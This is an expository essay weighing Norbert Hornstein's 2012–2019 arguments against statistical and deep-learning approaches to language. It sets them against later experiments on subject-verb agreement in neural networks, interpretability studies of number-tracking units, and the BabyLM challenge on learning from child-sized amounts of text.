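# How Norbert Hornstein's critique of statistical linguistics fares after large language models

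## What Hornstein argued about statistics and deep learning from 2012 to 2019

Norbert Hornstein is a linguist at the University of Maryland who works in generative grammar, the research programme that Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s. On his blog, Faculty of Language, he argued for years that statistics over large bodies of data, and later deep learning, could not replace a theory of the human capacity for language. Large language models, which learn to predict words from enormous quantities of text, have since learned to write fluent, grammatical prose. How well his case holds up against them varies by argument, because some involve predictions about machines and others concern what a scientific explanation is.

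Hornstein came to Chomsky through philosophy. He recalled in Faculty of Language's *Happy 90th Birthday* (2018) that as a student at McGill in the early 1970s he took classes from Harry Bracken, who taught Chomsky as the twentieth-century heir of Descartes. Nearly everything Hornstein later wrote about computers returns to the dispute between rationalists and empiricists. He started the blog in September 2012 because he was irritated by press coverage of the linguist Daniel Everett, whose work on Pirahã, an Amazonian language, journalists had presented as a problem for Chomsky's theory. In Faculty of Language's *Pulling back* (2018), he counted more than 600 posts and announced that he would post less so that he could write one last book. The posts are hasty and rude, but their reasoning is usually more careful than their tone suggests.

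### The ideas he was defending

A generative grammar is an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each sentence of a language and yields an unlimited number of sentences. Chomsky claims that every speaker has such a system in their head without being able to state it. Two of Hornstein's examples, "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please", differ only in the adjective, but John does the pleasing in the first and somebody else pleases John in the second. English speakers do not mix them up, and the knowledge they use to tell them apart does not show in the word order. Linguists call this knowledge competence, and they call what a speaker does with it, under the limits of memory and attention, performance.

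A sentence is grammatical if the grammar generates it and acceptable if it sounds good to a speaker. Acceptability depends partly on grammar, but also on the sentence's length, how common its words are and how ordinary the thought is. A sentence can have either property without the other, and Hornstein gave an example of each case in his Faculty of Language post *On Norvig on Chomsky on Stats* (2012). The rules of English allow "that that that Bill kissed Mary is fine is certain is deplorable", but it sounds bad to speakers. The second example, "more people visited Rome last year than I did", sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it means.

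Universal grammar is whatever unlearned equipment a child brings to language learning that makes a human grammar attainable. The main reason for believing in it is the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences a child hears are too few and too haphazard to fix the grammar the child ends up with, and nobody explains the rules, so something unlearned must supply the rest. In *The Merge Hypothesis* (2024), Hornstein uses Chomsky's name for this puzzle, Plato's Problem, and explains that the richer the child's starting equipment, the less guidance the child needs from the data.

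### November 2012: three uses of statistics

Hornstein's first argument was a reply to Peter Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, a long response to remarks Chomsky made at a symposium at MIT in 2011. Chomsky had complained that people who build statistical models count it a success to approximate "unanalyzed data", a notion of success he thought new in the history of science. Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, had spent about fourteen years trying to make logical rules work on language before he switched to probabilities.

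Norvig conceded that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right. He also agreed that a Markov chain, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot handle English. If enough "evers" separate "I never" from "fiddle", the subject is no longer among the words the model uses to predict the verb. But that objection applies to only one old kind of model. Chomsky had also used the grammatical but senseless sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" against such models, arguing that neither it nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in a speaker's experience. Fernando Pereira, another computer scientist, trained a model on newspaper text and found the grammatical order 200,000 times more probable than the reverse. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books from 1800 to 1954, a range chosen to exclude Chomsky's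 sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

Norvig also claimed that grammaticality is a matter of probability. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, so a yes-or-no grammar has to exclude "It quaked her bowels", even though somebody wrote that sentence. The grammarian can dismiss it as an error, or loosen the rule and admit many sentences that should be excluded. A probabilistic grammar can instead give the use with an object a low probability. Norvig thought that listening also supported his view, since a hearer has to guess the most likely message behind a noisy signal.

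Hornstein responded by distinguishing three uses of statistics: to test a theory, to form part of one, or to stand in for one. He thought nobody could object to testing, but he found it mostly fussy because linguists' informal judgments were already reliable. The neuroscientist William Matchin later gave figures for this reliability in a guest post on Faculty of Language. When experimenters tested judgments from a standard textbook and a leading journal on untrained speakers, 95 to 98 per cent of the judgments were replicated.

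Hornstein also accepted, in principle, that a theory could include probabilities. A parser, the process that assigns a structure to incoming words, may well use frequencies to work faster, but that does not show that the knowledge behind it is statistical. Many factors affect whether a sentence seems acceptable, so speakers' judgments can vary even when the underlying grammar is strictly yes-or-no. In much of the language, judgments do not vary at all. For example, speakers consistently take "John is eager to please" to mean that John wants to please someone, not that he wants someone to please him.

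This is logically right, but it leaves the matter open, because wavering judgments do not prove that grammar is either probabilistic or categorical. Hornstein acknowledged this when he said it would be fine with him if someone showed that acceptability depends on degrees of grammaticality. His examples of certainty also concern what a sentence means, while Norvig's concern whether a marginal sentence is English at all, so they hardly bear on the same question. A reader commenting on Faculty of Language had a better case. Speakers of Modern Greek usually put a demonstrative at the front of the noun phrase and sometimes at the end, and no linguist had managed to find a difference in meaning. Sociolinguists have studied such variation for decades and keep finding that the proportions are stable, though nothing predicts exactly which form a speaker will use. If the proportions are stable, speakers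 have presumably learned something like them.

Hornstein called the belief that enough counting can replace a theory "pernicious." He borrowed his main objection from the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who argued that the observations that matter in science are mostly ones that experimenters have contrived, and that ordinary experience hides them. A linguist can ask about a sentence that nobody would ever utter, and the fact that it is unacceptable is often what is informative. A corpus records what people did say, so it doesn't contain such sentences marked as unacceptable. Counting also requires someone to decide which categories to count, and a person in a hurry will count surface features.

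It is less clear that Norvig held the view Hornstein attacked. He wrote that neither fact-gathering nor theory can progress alone. But he also sided with the statistician Leo Breiman, who urged his colleagues to accept a function that predicts new data well even if its form bears no relation to the natural process that generated the data. That position is close enough to the one Hornstein attacked that their disagreement was real.

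### September 2017: the perfect mimic

By 2017 Hornstein's target was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Two publications had provoked him. One was Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater's manifesto for an "integrated approach" to language, which he mocked as a brave defence of a truism in Faculty of Language's *Language vs linguistics, again; the case of Christiansen and Chater* (2017). The other was an article in *Wired*, which suggested that, with enough data, correlation could replace causal models, so that science might advance without mechanistic explanation.

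He replied with the mimicry argument in the Faculty of Language post *Explanation, prediction and control* (2017). Suppose someone builds a system that rates every sentence exactly as a typical native speaker would, but nobody has any idea how it does so. Hornstein argued that science would gain nothing from it, because native speakers can already do this, and can paraphrase and rhyme as well. The scientific problem is how they do it, and a system that nobody understands cannot help explain that.

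Hornstein's critique rests on a view of science that he traces to Galileo. On this view, a few simple causes interact to produce what we observe, and a good idealization isolates them. For example, the gravitational constant is easiest to determine with two perfect spheres, although most objects are not spheres and gravity works the same way on all of them. Science should therefore not aim to cover all the data. Practical control, however, does not require understanding the causes. People took aspirin for headaches long before anyone knew how it worked, and Hornstein was willing to suppose that an opaque language machine could be very useful.

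The argument is valid, but it applies only to networks that are "uninterpretable", a condition Hornstein included each time. In the same post he cited with approval the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who had recorded from face-selective neurons at the highest stage of the visual system and reported that she could see "no black box" there. So he had no objection to a network whose workings researchers can interpret, and how much they can interpret is an empirical question. Norvig had earlier suggested an easier way to learn about a model. No one can understand billions of parameters by inspecting them one by one, but researchers can study where a model succeeds and fails, and how well it learns as the data change. That last kind of study is hard to do with native speakers, since researchers may not limit the sentences a child hears.

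Norvig's essay contains a good illustration of what Hornstein wanted. If *n* Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another, the number of handshakes can be given by the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 or by a table of the answers for zero to nine justices. Over that range, the formula and the table are the same function, but if Congress adds a tenth justice, only the formula still works (45 handshakes). Hornstein's mimic is as unenlightening as the table. But a system that rates sentences that were not in its training data must have something more like the formula inside it, whether or not anyone has worked out what it is.

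Generative linguists also have difficulty explaining how speakers use language. On Faculty of Language, Matchin quoted Chomsky's statement that a generative grammar is "not a model for a speaker or a hearer", and found it mysterious how such a static body of knowledge does anything in real time. In a discussion among readers of Leiter Reports' interview *Norbert Hornstein (Maryland) on linguistics, rationalism, Chomsky, and more* (2022), a linguist with Chomskyan training wrote that nobody claims speakers perform Merge, the operation that combines two expressions into a larger one, as they talk. A grammar explains how speakers manage only in the sense that it states what they know, so anyone who requires more of a neural network should require it of a grammar too.

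### January 2018: features and constituents

In Faculty of Language's *Gary Marcus on deep learning* (2018), Hornstein endorsed two critiques of deep learning by the psychologist Gary Marcus as much better than his own attempts. Marcus distinguished two kinds of hierarchy. In the first, features are made of simpler features, as when a network that reads print builds lines out of pixels, letters out of lines and words out of letters. Marcus thought deep learning was the best method ever for detecting such features. Sentences have the second kind. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the first five words form a unit, or constituent, which contains the smaller constituent "to the cabinet". The verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", the head noun of the whole unit, even though "cabinet" is closer. To follow this rule, a system has to refer to the parts of a larger whole, and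 Marcus held that deep learning does this badly.

That is a large gap for a generative linguist. Hornstein's 2024 book rests on the principle that two elements can be grammatically related only if they have merged, meaning that they formed a constituent together at some point. He also thought the failure had been known for decades. Linguists before Chomsky had hoped to discover grammars by working up from the observable material, and Chomsky had shown the limits of their procedures sixty years earlier.

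Marcus also complained that networks could not extrapolate as people do, because they had no operations over variables. A person who learns a rule from a few examples can apply it to items quite unlike those examples, because the rule contains a variable, a slot that anything of the right type can fill.

These are claims about what networks can do, and researchers had already begun to test them. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, had asked whether a recurrent network could learn English subject-verb agreement. Marcus allowed that engineers could build operations over variables into a network, and Hornstein replied that the result would no longer be a pure deep learning device. But if success alone makes a network impure, no result can count against the claim. A fair test requires the critic to say beforehand which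 parts of the design count as built in.

### January and November 2018: learning from little

Two weeks before the Marcus post, Hornstein had reviewed on Faculty of Language a paper by the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. They argued that people "learn a lot more from a lot less" than machines do, often needing only a few exposures to learn a new written character. They thought people could do this because they never start from scratch, but bring to the task an intuitive physics and psychology and an ability to build new ideas out of old ones. Hornstein agreed with nearly all of it but complained that they were too polite about deep learning.

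In November he returned to the theme on Faculty of Language, writing that human and animal learners need very few examples, and no one to label them, while deep learning needs vast amounts of data that people have already sorted and labeled. Four days later he cited a *New York Times* report about a Chinese company where two dozen young people labeled the cars, traffic lights and bread in photographs and videos. He concluded that any discussion of a move to unsupervised learning was "at this time, idle talk".

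These two claims have held up differently. The one about labels was already wrong for language when he made it. A language model learns by predicting words in running text, so the text supplies the answers and nobody has to label anything. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT had come out earlier that year, and both learned from raw text in this way before any fine-tuning on labelled examples. Companies later use human ratings to turn such a model into an assistant, but the model produces fluent sentences before that stage.

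The claim about the quantity of data is older and harder to dismiss. Chomsky had objected in the 1960s that no child could learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds. Norvig replied that no one imagines a learner setting them one at a time. This answers the arithmetic objection but does not show how little text a network can learn from. Only training a network on the amount of language a child receives would show that.

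### November 2018: what kind of innate structure

Hornstein made probably the most durable of the five arguments the same month. Marcus and other critics of deep learning often asked how much innate machinery a mind needs, and Hornstein thought that asking this conceded too much. He argued that learning requires a mechanism, and that this mechanism cannot be a product of the learning it makes possible. It is therefore innate, in the thin sense that nobody learned it. So everyone believes in innate structure, the empiricist Quine as much as Chomsky, and the only question is which structure. Hornstein also had a tactical objection, because if the debate is about how much is innate, Ockham's razor favours whoever posits least, which gives the empiricists an advantage.

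He said that empiricists assume all ideas come from the senses and are linked by association. It follows that learning works the same way in every domain, by tracking the frequencies of sensory inputs. Rationalists deny both assumptions. Hornstein thought that the attempt to build concepts out of sense data had collapsed early in the twentieth century and that deep learning was repeating it with pixels. He had made a related point in January about AlphaGo, the program that beat the human champions at Go. Its makers took its success as evidence against rationalism, but Marcus found specialised machinery built into it throughout.

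Norvig had come close to agreeing. He called it undeniable that humans have some innate capability to learn language, and said nobody knew whether it was specific to language or part of something more general. So the remaining disagreement is only over whether any of the unlearned structure is specific to language.

Hornstein has come to posit surprisingly little innate structure specific to language. In *The Merge Hypothesis*, he writes that a rich endowment would solve Plato's Problem, but the richer and more specialised it is, the harder it is to explain how humans evolved it from ancestors who had no language. He therefore tries to posit only one operation special to language, Merge, and to derive the rest from general features of cognition. In the end, he treats only one part of Merge as special, the labelling of the unit it forms. So the amount of innate structure does matter to him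 when that structure is specific to language. His proposal also gives experimenters something definite to look for, namely whether a learner with no such operation built in still arrives at constituents.

### The posts after 2018, and what evidence can reach

By the spring of 2019, the linguist Bill Idsardi and guest writers were writing the posts on the blog Faculty of Language (2019), mostly about speech sounds. An unsigned post that May summarized one side of a journal debate on neural networks and generative grammar as "NNs learn GGs sometimes, sorta". In the opening pages of *The Merge Hypothesis*, Hornstein calls generative grammar "a resounding success" and defends it against critics disappointed with its most recent phase, but he does not mention machine learning there. His arguments on the blog concern the systems of 2012 to 2018, and anyone who applies them to today's language models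 is extending them for him.

Some of Hornstein's arguments extend easily to large language models because they are empirical. If a network handled constituents correctly in sentences unlike those it had learned from, that would count against the argument he took from Marcus. If a network acquired English grammar without labels, from only as many words as a child hears, that would count against his claim about data.

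Hornstein's arguments from 2012 and 2017 are conceptual. No test score bears on whether counting can replace theory, or on whether an opaque copy explains anything, since he assumes from the start that the copy would score perfectly. But each argument also depends at one point on a factual claim. In 2012 he relied on the lack of convincing evidence for graded grammaticality, and in 2017 he assumed that no one can see inside the machine.

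Experiments on neural networks bear only indirectly on what kind of structure is innate, because they cannot show what is in a child's head. But if a network with only general-purpose biases, trained on input like a child's, learned a pattern that linguists had attributed to universal grammar, they would need another reason for that attribution.

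## Tests of whether trained networks follow grammatical structure

Most experimenters who have tested Marcus's claim that deep learning handles constituents badly have used subject-verb agreement, which depends on constituent structure.

### How the agreement test works

Given the beginning of a sentence, a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the agreement test, the experimenter gives it "the keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". The model passes if the grammatical word, "are", gets the higher probability. For example, it would pass if "are" got 0.12 and "is" got 0.05. The experimenter ignores the other words, such as "were" and "in", which would share the remaining 0.83. The sentences with "are" and "is" form a minimal pair, which is linguists' term for two sentences that differ in one respect and of which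 only one is grammatical.

The word "cabinet" makes the test hard because it is singular and stands right before the verb. A model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Psychologists call such a noun an attractor because it draws people into errors too. Random guessing scores 50 per cent, but the nearest-noun rule scores zero on sentences like this one. A score well below 50 per cent therefore suggests that the attractors are misleading the model.

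### Results with LSTMs, 2016 to 2018

Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million test items from Wikipedia. They used an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory of it. They first trained a small one to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from the words before it, using the correct answers as feedback. It erred on only 0.83 per cent of sentences overall and on 17.6 per cent of those with four attractors.

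The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because most sentences are easy. A second network that received only the nouns erred on just 4.2 per cent. On sentences with four attractors, however, noun-only networks erred up to 84 per cent of the time, so the network that received every word must have been using more than a list of nouns.

Language models learn by predicting words, not by training directly on agreement, so Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM only to predict the next word. It got 6.78 per cent of sentences wrong overall, and more than half of those with four attractors. They then tried a Google language model with about a billion parameters. A single attractor raised its error rate to 28.5 per cent, and with four it did worse than if it had always answered "singular". They concluded that predicting words was not enough to teach a network agreement. This was some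 of the best evidence available when Hornstein endorsed Marcus's critique, and it supported their position.

In March 2018, Gulordava, Bojanowski, Linzen and colleagues reported in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* that LSTMs trained only to predict words could handle grammatical agreement well. They trained the networks on unlabelled Wikipedia text in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, and tested them on sentences with at least three words separating the two that had to agree.

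In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose the plural verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To rule this out, "Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" also tested networks on sentences whose content words had been replaced with random ones of the same grammatical form, such as "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The verb must still agree with its subject in these strings, but the network can't use meaning to choose its form.

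In Italian, the networks chose correctly in 92.1 per cent of the ordinary sentences and 85.5 per cent of the nonsense ones. Native speakers scored 94.5 and 88.4 per cent on the same test. A model that used only the four preceding words scored 52.8 per cent on the nonsense sentences, barely better than guessing. The LSTMs also did well in Russian and Hebrew. They did worst in English, with 81.0 per cent on ordinary sentences and 74.1 on nonsense, though the English test had only 41 original sentences and some of them were ambiguous. Gulordava and colleagues also reran the 2016 test and came close to the score of the network that Linzen had trained directly on grammatical number. They attributed the improvement to more careful tuning. The earlier failure was therefore specific to the networks tested and did not show that word prediction cannot teach agreement.

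All this learning was from raw text, and the paper appeared eight months before Hornstein dismissed talk of unsupervised learning as idle.

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) then made the test harder. Marvin and Linzen used templates to build about 350,000 minimal pairs, trained an LSTM of Gulordava's design on the same English text, and asked people online to judge the same kinds of pairs. The network did well when the subject and verb were adjacent but badly when a phrase or clause separated them.

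| Construction | Example (the verb tested is in italics) | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject next to verb | The author *laughs* | 94% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 57% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater *smile* | 56% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love *swims* | 50% | 85% |
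| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents *love* swims | 84% | 78% |

Some of these failures had little to do with structure. Even in the simplest sentences, the network's accuracy was 100 per cent with "is" and "are" but only 60 per cent with "swims", which is presumably rarer in Wikipedia. Marvin and Linzen also compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which can penalise a network for irrelevant differences. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "most students have ever lived here" is not, but the network usually gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical kind. It did distinguish the two at "ever", but not by enough to offset the higher probability of the other words in the ungrammatical sentence. Still, a network with a fully abstract rule of agreement would not do so much worse with one verb than with another.

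The last row of the table is unusual because the network did better than the people. The verb "love" is next to its subject, "parents", and the competing noun, "farmer", is further back. Marvin and Linzen suggested that nearby nouns distract the network, while people confuse the two subjects. If so, the network and the people reached many of the same answers in different ways.

Marvin and Linzen wrote their own sentences partly because hard ones are rare in ordinary text and barely affect a model's average score. They cited a comparison in which an early transformer predicted text slightly better than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult cases of agreement. Linzen and Baroni (2021) pointed out that rare constructions are often the most informative for linguistic theory, whereas practical success depends mainly on common ones. This weakens Norvig's argument that engineering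 success is evidence about language. It also supports Hornstein's 2012 claim that the informative observations are mostly ones somebody has contrived, as Marvin and Linzen's test sentences were.

### Number units and nested sentences

A test score does not show how a network reaches its answers. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* by switching off the 1,300 units in Gulordava's English network one at a time. Each unit is a simple element that computes a number. Only two had a large and consistent effect on agreement across an intervening noun.

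One of these units handles plural subjects. Switching it off reduced the network's accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" from 92 to 48 per cent. The other handles singular subjects, and switching it off reduced accuracy from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent. Even the 87.2 per cent is far above the 57 per cent that Marvin and Linzen found for prepositional phrases, with the same network design and training text. Their choice of verbs may account for part of the difference.

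Each LSTM unit has a memory cell, which the network updates at every word by a simple rule:

new content = *f* × old content + *i* × incoming information

Both *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1. At the subject, a number unit's *f* should be near 0 and its *i* near 1, so that it discards its old content and stores the subject's number. From then until the verb arrives, *f* should be near 1 and *i* near 0, so that "car" cannot overwrite "boys". Lakretz and colleagues found a third unit that seems to control this. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when another verb comes in between. It has unusually strong connections to the number units, which push *f* up and *i* down until the verb arrives.

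The network also has ten units that track whether the latest noun is singular or plural. When it answered wrongly, the two long-range units were nearly always right, so the other ten had probably interfered. The network had learned, and used, both a mechanism that follows structure and one that matches the nearest noun. This is more direct evidence against Marcus than any score, since nobody had built subjects, verbs or phrases into the network. But signalling that a verb is still to come is much less than fully analysing the sentence into constituents.

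The mechanism also has an obvious weakness, because it can store only one grammatical number (singular or plural) at a time. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store the number of "boy" until "knows" while also storing the number of "farmer" until "watches". In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) predicted that the network would make errors on the inner verb, here "watches". They tested an LSTM trained on Italian and 61 Italian students, who read sentences one word at a time and reported grammatical violations. The network did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number.

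The students also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. But they stayed above chance, and lengthening the inner dependency did not hurt them significantly more. So the network lacked people's ability to handle one long dependency inside another, which is close to what Marcus had in mind. Still, examining the network's mechanism had produced a correct prediction about where people make errors.

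### Transformers and current models

Today's large language models are transformers, which relate each word directly to other words in the context instead of passing everything through a running memory. At first this did not seem to help with nesting. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) tested four transformers in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. The models were nearly perfect when the inner subject and verb were adjacent, but below chance when three words separated them.

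Lampinen (2024), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, objected that the comparison was unfair. The Italian students received instructions, 40 practice sentences and feedback after every answer, whereas the transformers received only the test sentence. Lampinen added a few example sentences before each test item. According to Lappin's (2026) summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, with only two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version beat them on almost all the nested structures. Both versions improved further with eight examples.

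The examples contained less information than the students' instructions, and Lampinen found that changing their structures and words made little difference, which suggests that the models did not learn the construction from them. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may do no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. Generative linguists should be sympathetic to this argument, because it applies their own distinction between competence and performance to a model.

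Lappin concludes that large language models now outperform people on agreement. He accepts Oh and Linzen's 2025 explanation that a transformer has perfect access to a long stretch of text, while people have limited memory. On this account, the models' advantage comes from memory, and their higher scores do not show that they have a better grammar than ours, or even a similar one. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) is more sceptical. It also cites Lampinen's results, but stresses that Chinchilla often failed on the harder items, and suggests that models may be learning increasingly complex heuristics instead of a general rule.

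Invented words are one way to test whether a model has learned a rule or only familiar word combinations. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a test with 2,800 sentence pairs and up to three attractors, in which the subject can be a made-up noun, "wug" or "wugs". A model cannot have learned which verbs usually follow a word it has never seen, so success requires something like the variables that Marcus said networks lacked. The paper concludes that models do generalize in this way.

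The Chinchilla models date from 2022, so Lappin's comparison with people probably understates what current models can do. The claim that deep learning cannot handle constituents is no longer tenable, at least for agreement.

### How far researchers can read a network

The number units already showed that researchers could partly interpret an LSTM, whereas Hornstein assumed in his mimicry argument that the network was opaque. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) also partly interpreted BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in blanks in sentences.

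At each layer of processing, BERT represents each word as a list of 768 numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Hao and Linzen looked for directions in that space that separate singular subjects from plural ones, and found that eight were enough. They then moved each point along those directions towards the opposite number. If *h* is the original point and *n* is the part of it that lies along the eight directions, the altered point is

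*h* − *αn*

Setting *α* to 1 erases the information about number. Setting it to 2 produces a mirror image, so the rest of the network should process a singular subject as plural. Hao and Linzen got their strongest results with *α* equal to 5.

The test sentences, such as "the author that the teachers admire is happy", had the main verb left blank. BERT chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7 per cent of the time, but altering its internal representation of every word at the eighth layer made it choose wrongly 84.6 per cent of the time. The same change had no effect on BERT's predictions for words other than nouns and verbs, so it had affected number and little else. The result also held for 25 other copies of BERT trained from different random starting settings. This shows where BERT stores the subject's number and that it uses this information, but not how it works out which noun is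 the subject, which is the step that depends on constituents. The test sentences also followed a single template.

Later work has extended this to larger models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examined seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and found that they used the same units for different types of agreement. That would be surprising if the models had learned a separate trick for each construction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons (units) were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard agreement test. Agreement is now so familiar that *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses Marvin and Linzen's sentences to test a new method for finding such circuits.

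However, agreement may be unusually easy to trace, and for years most researchers thought single neurons were generally unreadable because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued that this was largely a mistake. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

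Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about the evangelist John, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer.

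But a network with too many neurons is not readable, even if each neuron is. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and others at Goodfire (2026) reported that one model needed only a small share of its neurons for any given word. A critic, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word as the smallest. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change to more urgent safety work.

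In 2017, researchers knew little about how language models handled grammar, so Hornstein could reasonably treat a perfect mimic as opaque. Agreement is no longer opaque, because researchers have found parts of the mechanism behind it, altered them and predicted the errors that followed. The rest of a large model's linguistic ability is still partly opaque, and a list of what thousands of neurons do would not by itself be the kind of theory Hornstein wanted, in which a few simple causes explain many facts.

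## Training experiments on how much data and built-in structure a learner needs

The models that now handle agreement well learned from far more text than any child hears. They needed no labeled data, but Hornstein's complaint about the amount of data still applies to the strongest of them.

The difference in quantity is easy to estimate. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, put a child's total at about 50 million words by the age of five, and the training text of current large models at trillions of words. Even a model with only one trillion has had

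1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 20,000

times as many words as a five-year-old. If the child goes on hearing 10 million words a year, the total reaches 100 million at age ten and the ratio falls to 10,000. At that rate, hearing a trillion words would take 100,000 years.

Generative linguists conclude that we can learn little about children from the success of such models. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, call it a notorious flaw of these networks that their training "far exceeds any human experience", quoting the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-authors. They are right about the evidence, because if a model learns English from a trillion words, nobody can infer that 50 million would have been enough. Some critics go further and call the models irrelevant to the study of human language, a view that Futrell and Mahowald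 (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, consider short-sighted. The amount of training data certainly doesn't make the models irrelevant, because an experimenter can train a model on less.

The quantity of data was also not Hornstein's main concern. *The significant gaps in the PoS argument* (Hornstein, 2018) describes three gaps between what children hear and what they end up knowing. First, speech is full of slips and half-finished thoughts, so children have to work out what the sentences were, which he thought ordinary statistics could handle. Second, children hear only sentences but end up with rules, and infinitely many rules fit any finite set of sentences. Third, the sentences that would decide between even the plausible rules may be missing from what a child hears, and more text of the same kind would not supply them.

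### What success or failure would mean

In the comments on that post, a reader pointed out that no learner can generalize without some inductive bias, meaning a preference for some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Hornstein agreed that only the content of the bias was in dispute. The reader added that a bias towards grammars would be enough to explain what children do, but that nobody had shown that it was necessary. Hornstein replied that this was logically possible and asked, "Wanna bet?" He thought sceptics should have to show that a learner could arrive at a grammar without any grammar-like assumptions.

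Researchers who train networks on limited text are in effect taking the bet. The usual networks have biases, as every learner does, but no built-in grammatical rules. If one learned a construction from input like a child's, that would undercut the poverty of the stimulus argument only for that construction.

A failure shows less, because another network, or the same one trained differently, might do better on the same text. Children also have advantages over a network trained on transcripts, since they can see what people are talking about and get a response when they speak.

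### The BabyLM challenge

The largest effort of this kind is the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023. Entrants train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. By the estimate above, these limits correspond to about ten years and one year of listening.

The organisers supply a collection of text, but entrants may use their own instead. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the current 100-million-word version. The largest part is 28.4 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. Most of the rest is children's stories, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles in simple English.

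Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the first year's winners did better on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, a large model that Meta had trained on the usual enormous amount of text. So at least some of what those tests measure does not require far more text than a person encounters.

The most widely used grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, has the best score among the models that Bazin and colleagues compared. It preferred the grammatical sentence in 81 per cent of pairs after training on 10 million words and in 86 per cent after training on 100 million. Individual people choose the expected answer about 90 per cent of the time, and pooling their answers raises the figure to 96. Tenfold more data therefore raised the model's score by only five points, which brought it fairly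 close to an individual adult's.

But GPT-BERT was trained under conditions quite unlike a child's. Only about a tenth of its text was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a larger language model, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from much more text than the rules allowed. The 2024 rules also let a model go through its text any number of times, and the organisers found that entries with more computing power scored higher. Since 2025 they have limited entries to about ten passes. That still allows a model in the larger division to process a billion words, counting repetitions, whereas a child hears each utterance once. The organisers defend the repetition on the grounds that children can return to sentences in memory, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers have given no evidence for this.

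An average score also hides large differences between constructions. In slides for a seminar talk, Warstadt (2023) compared versions of one model trained on 1 million to 30 billion words. About 10 million words were enough for the model to learn agreement, often with very high accuracy. On wh-questions in which the question word is far from its verb, the model was still improving after a billion words. Researchers built most of the case against Marcus on agreement, which is one of the easier things to learn.

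Linguists usually base the poverty of the stimulus argument on constructions that are rare in speech to children, rather than on agreement. Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test called PoSH-BENCH from such constructions. GPT-2, an early OpenAI network, scored 65 per cent on it after training on 10 million words. Bazin and colleagues report that it scored barely above chance on the items about forming questions, and that training it on 50 million words did not help.

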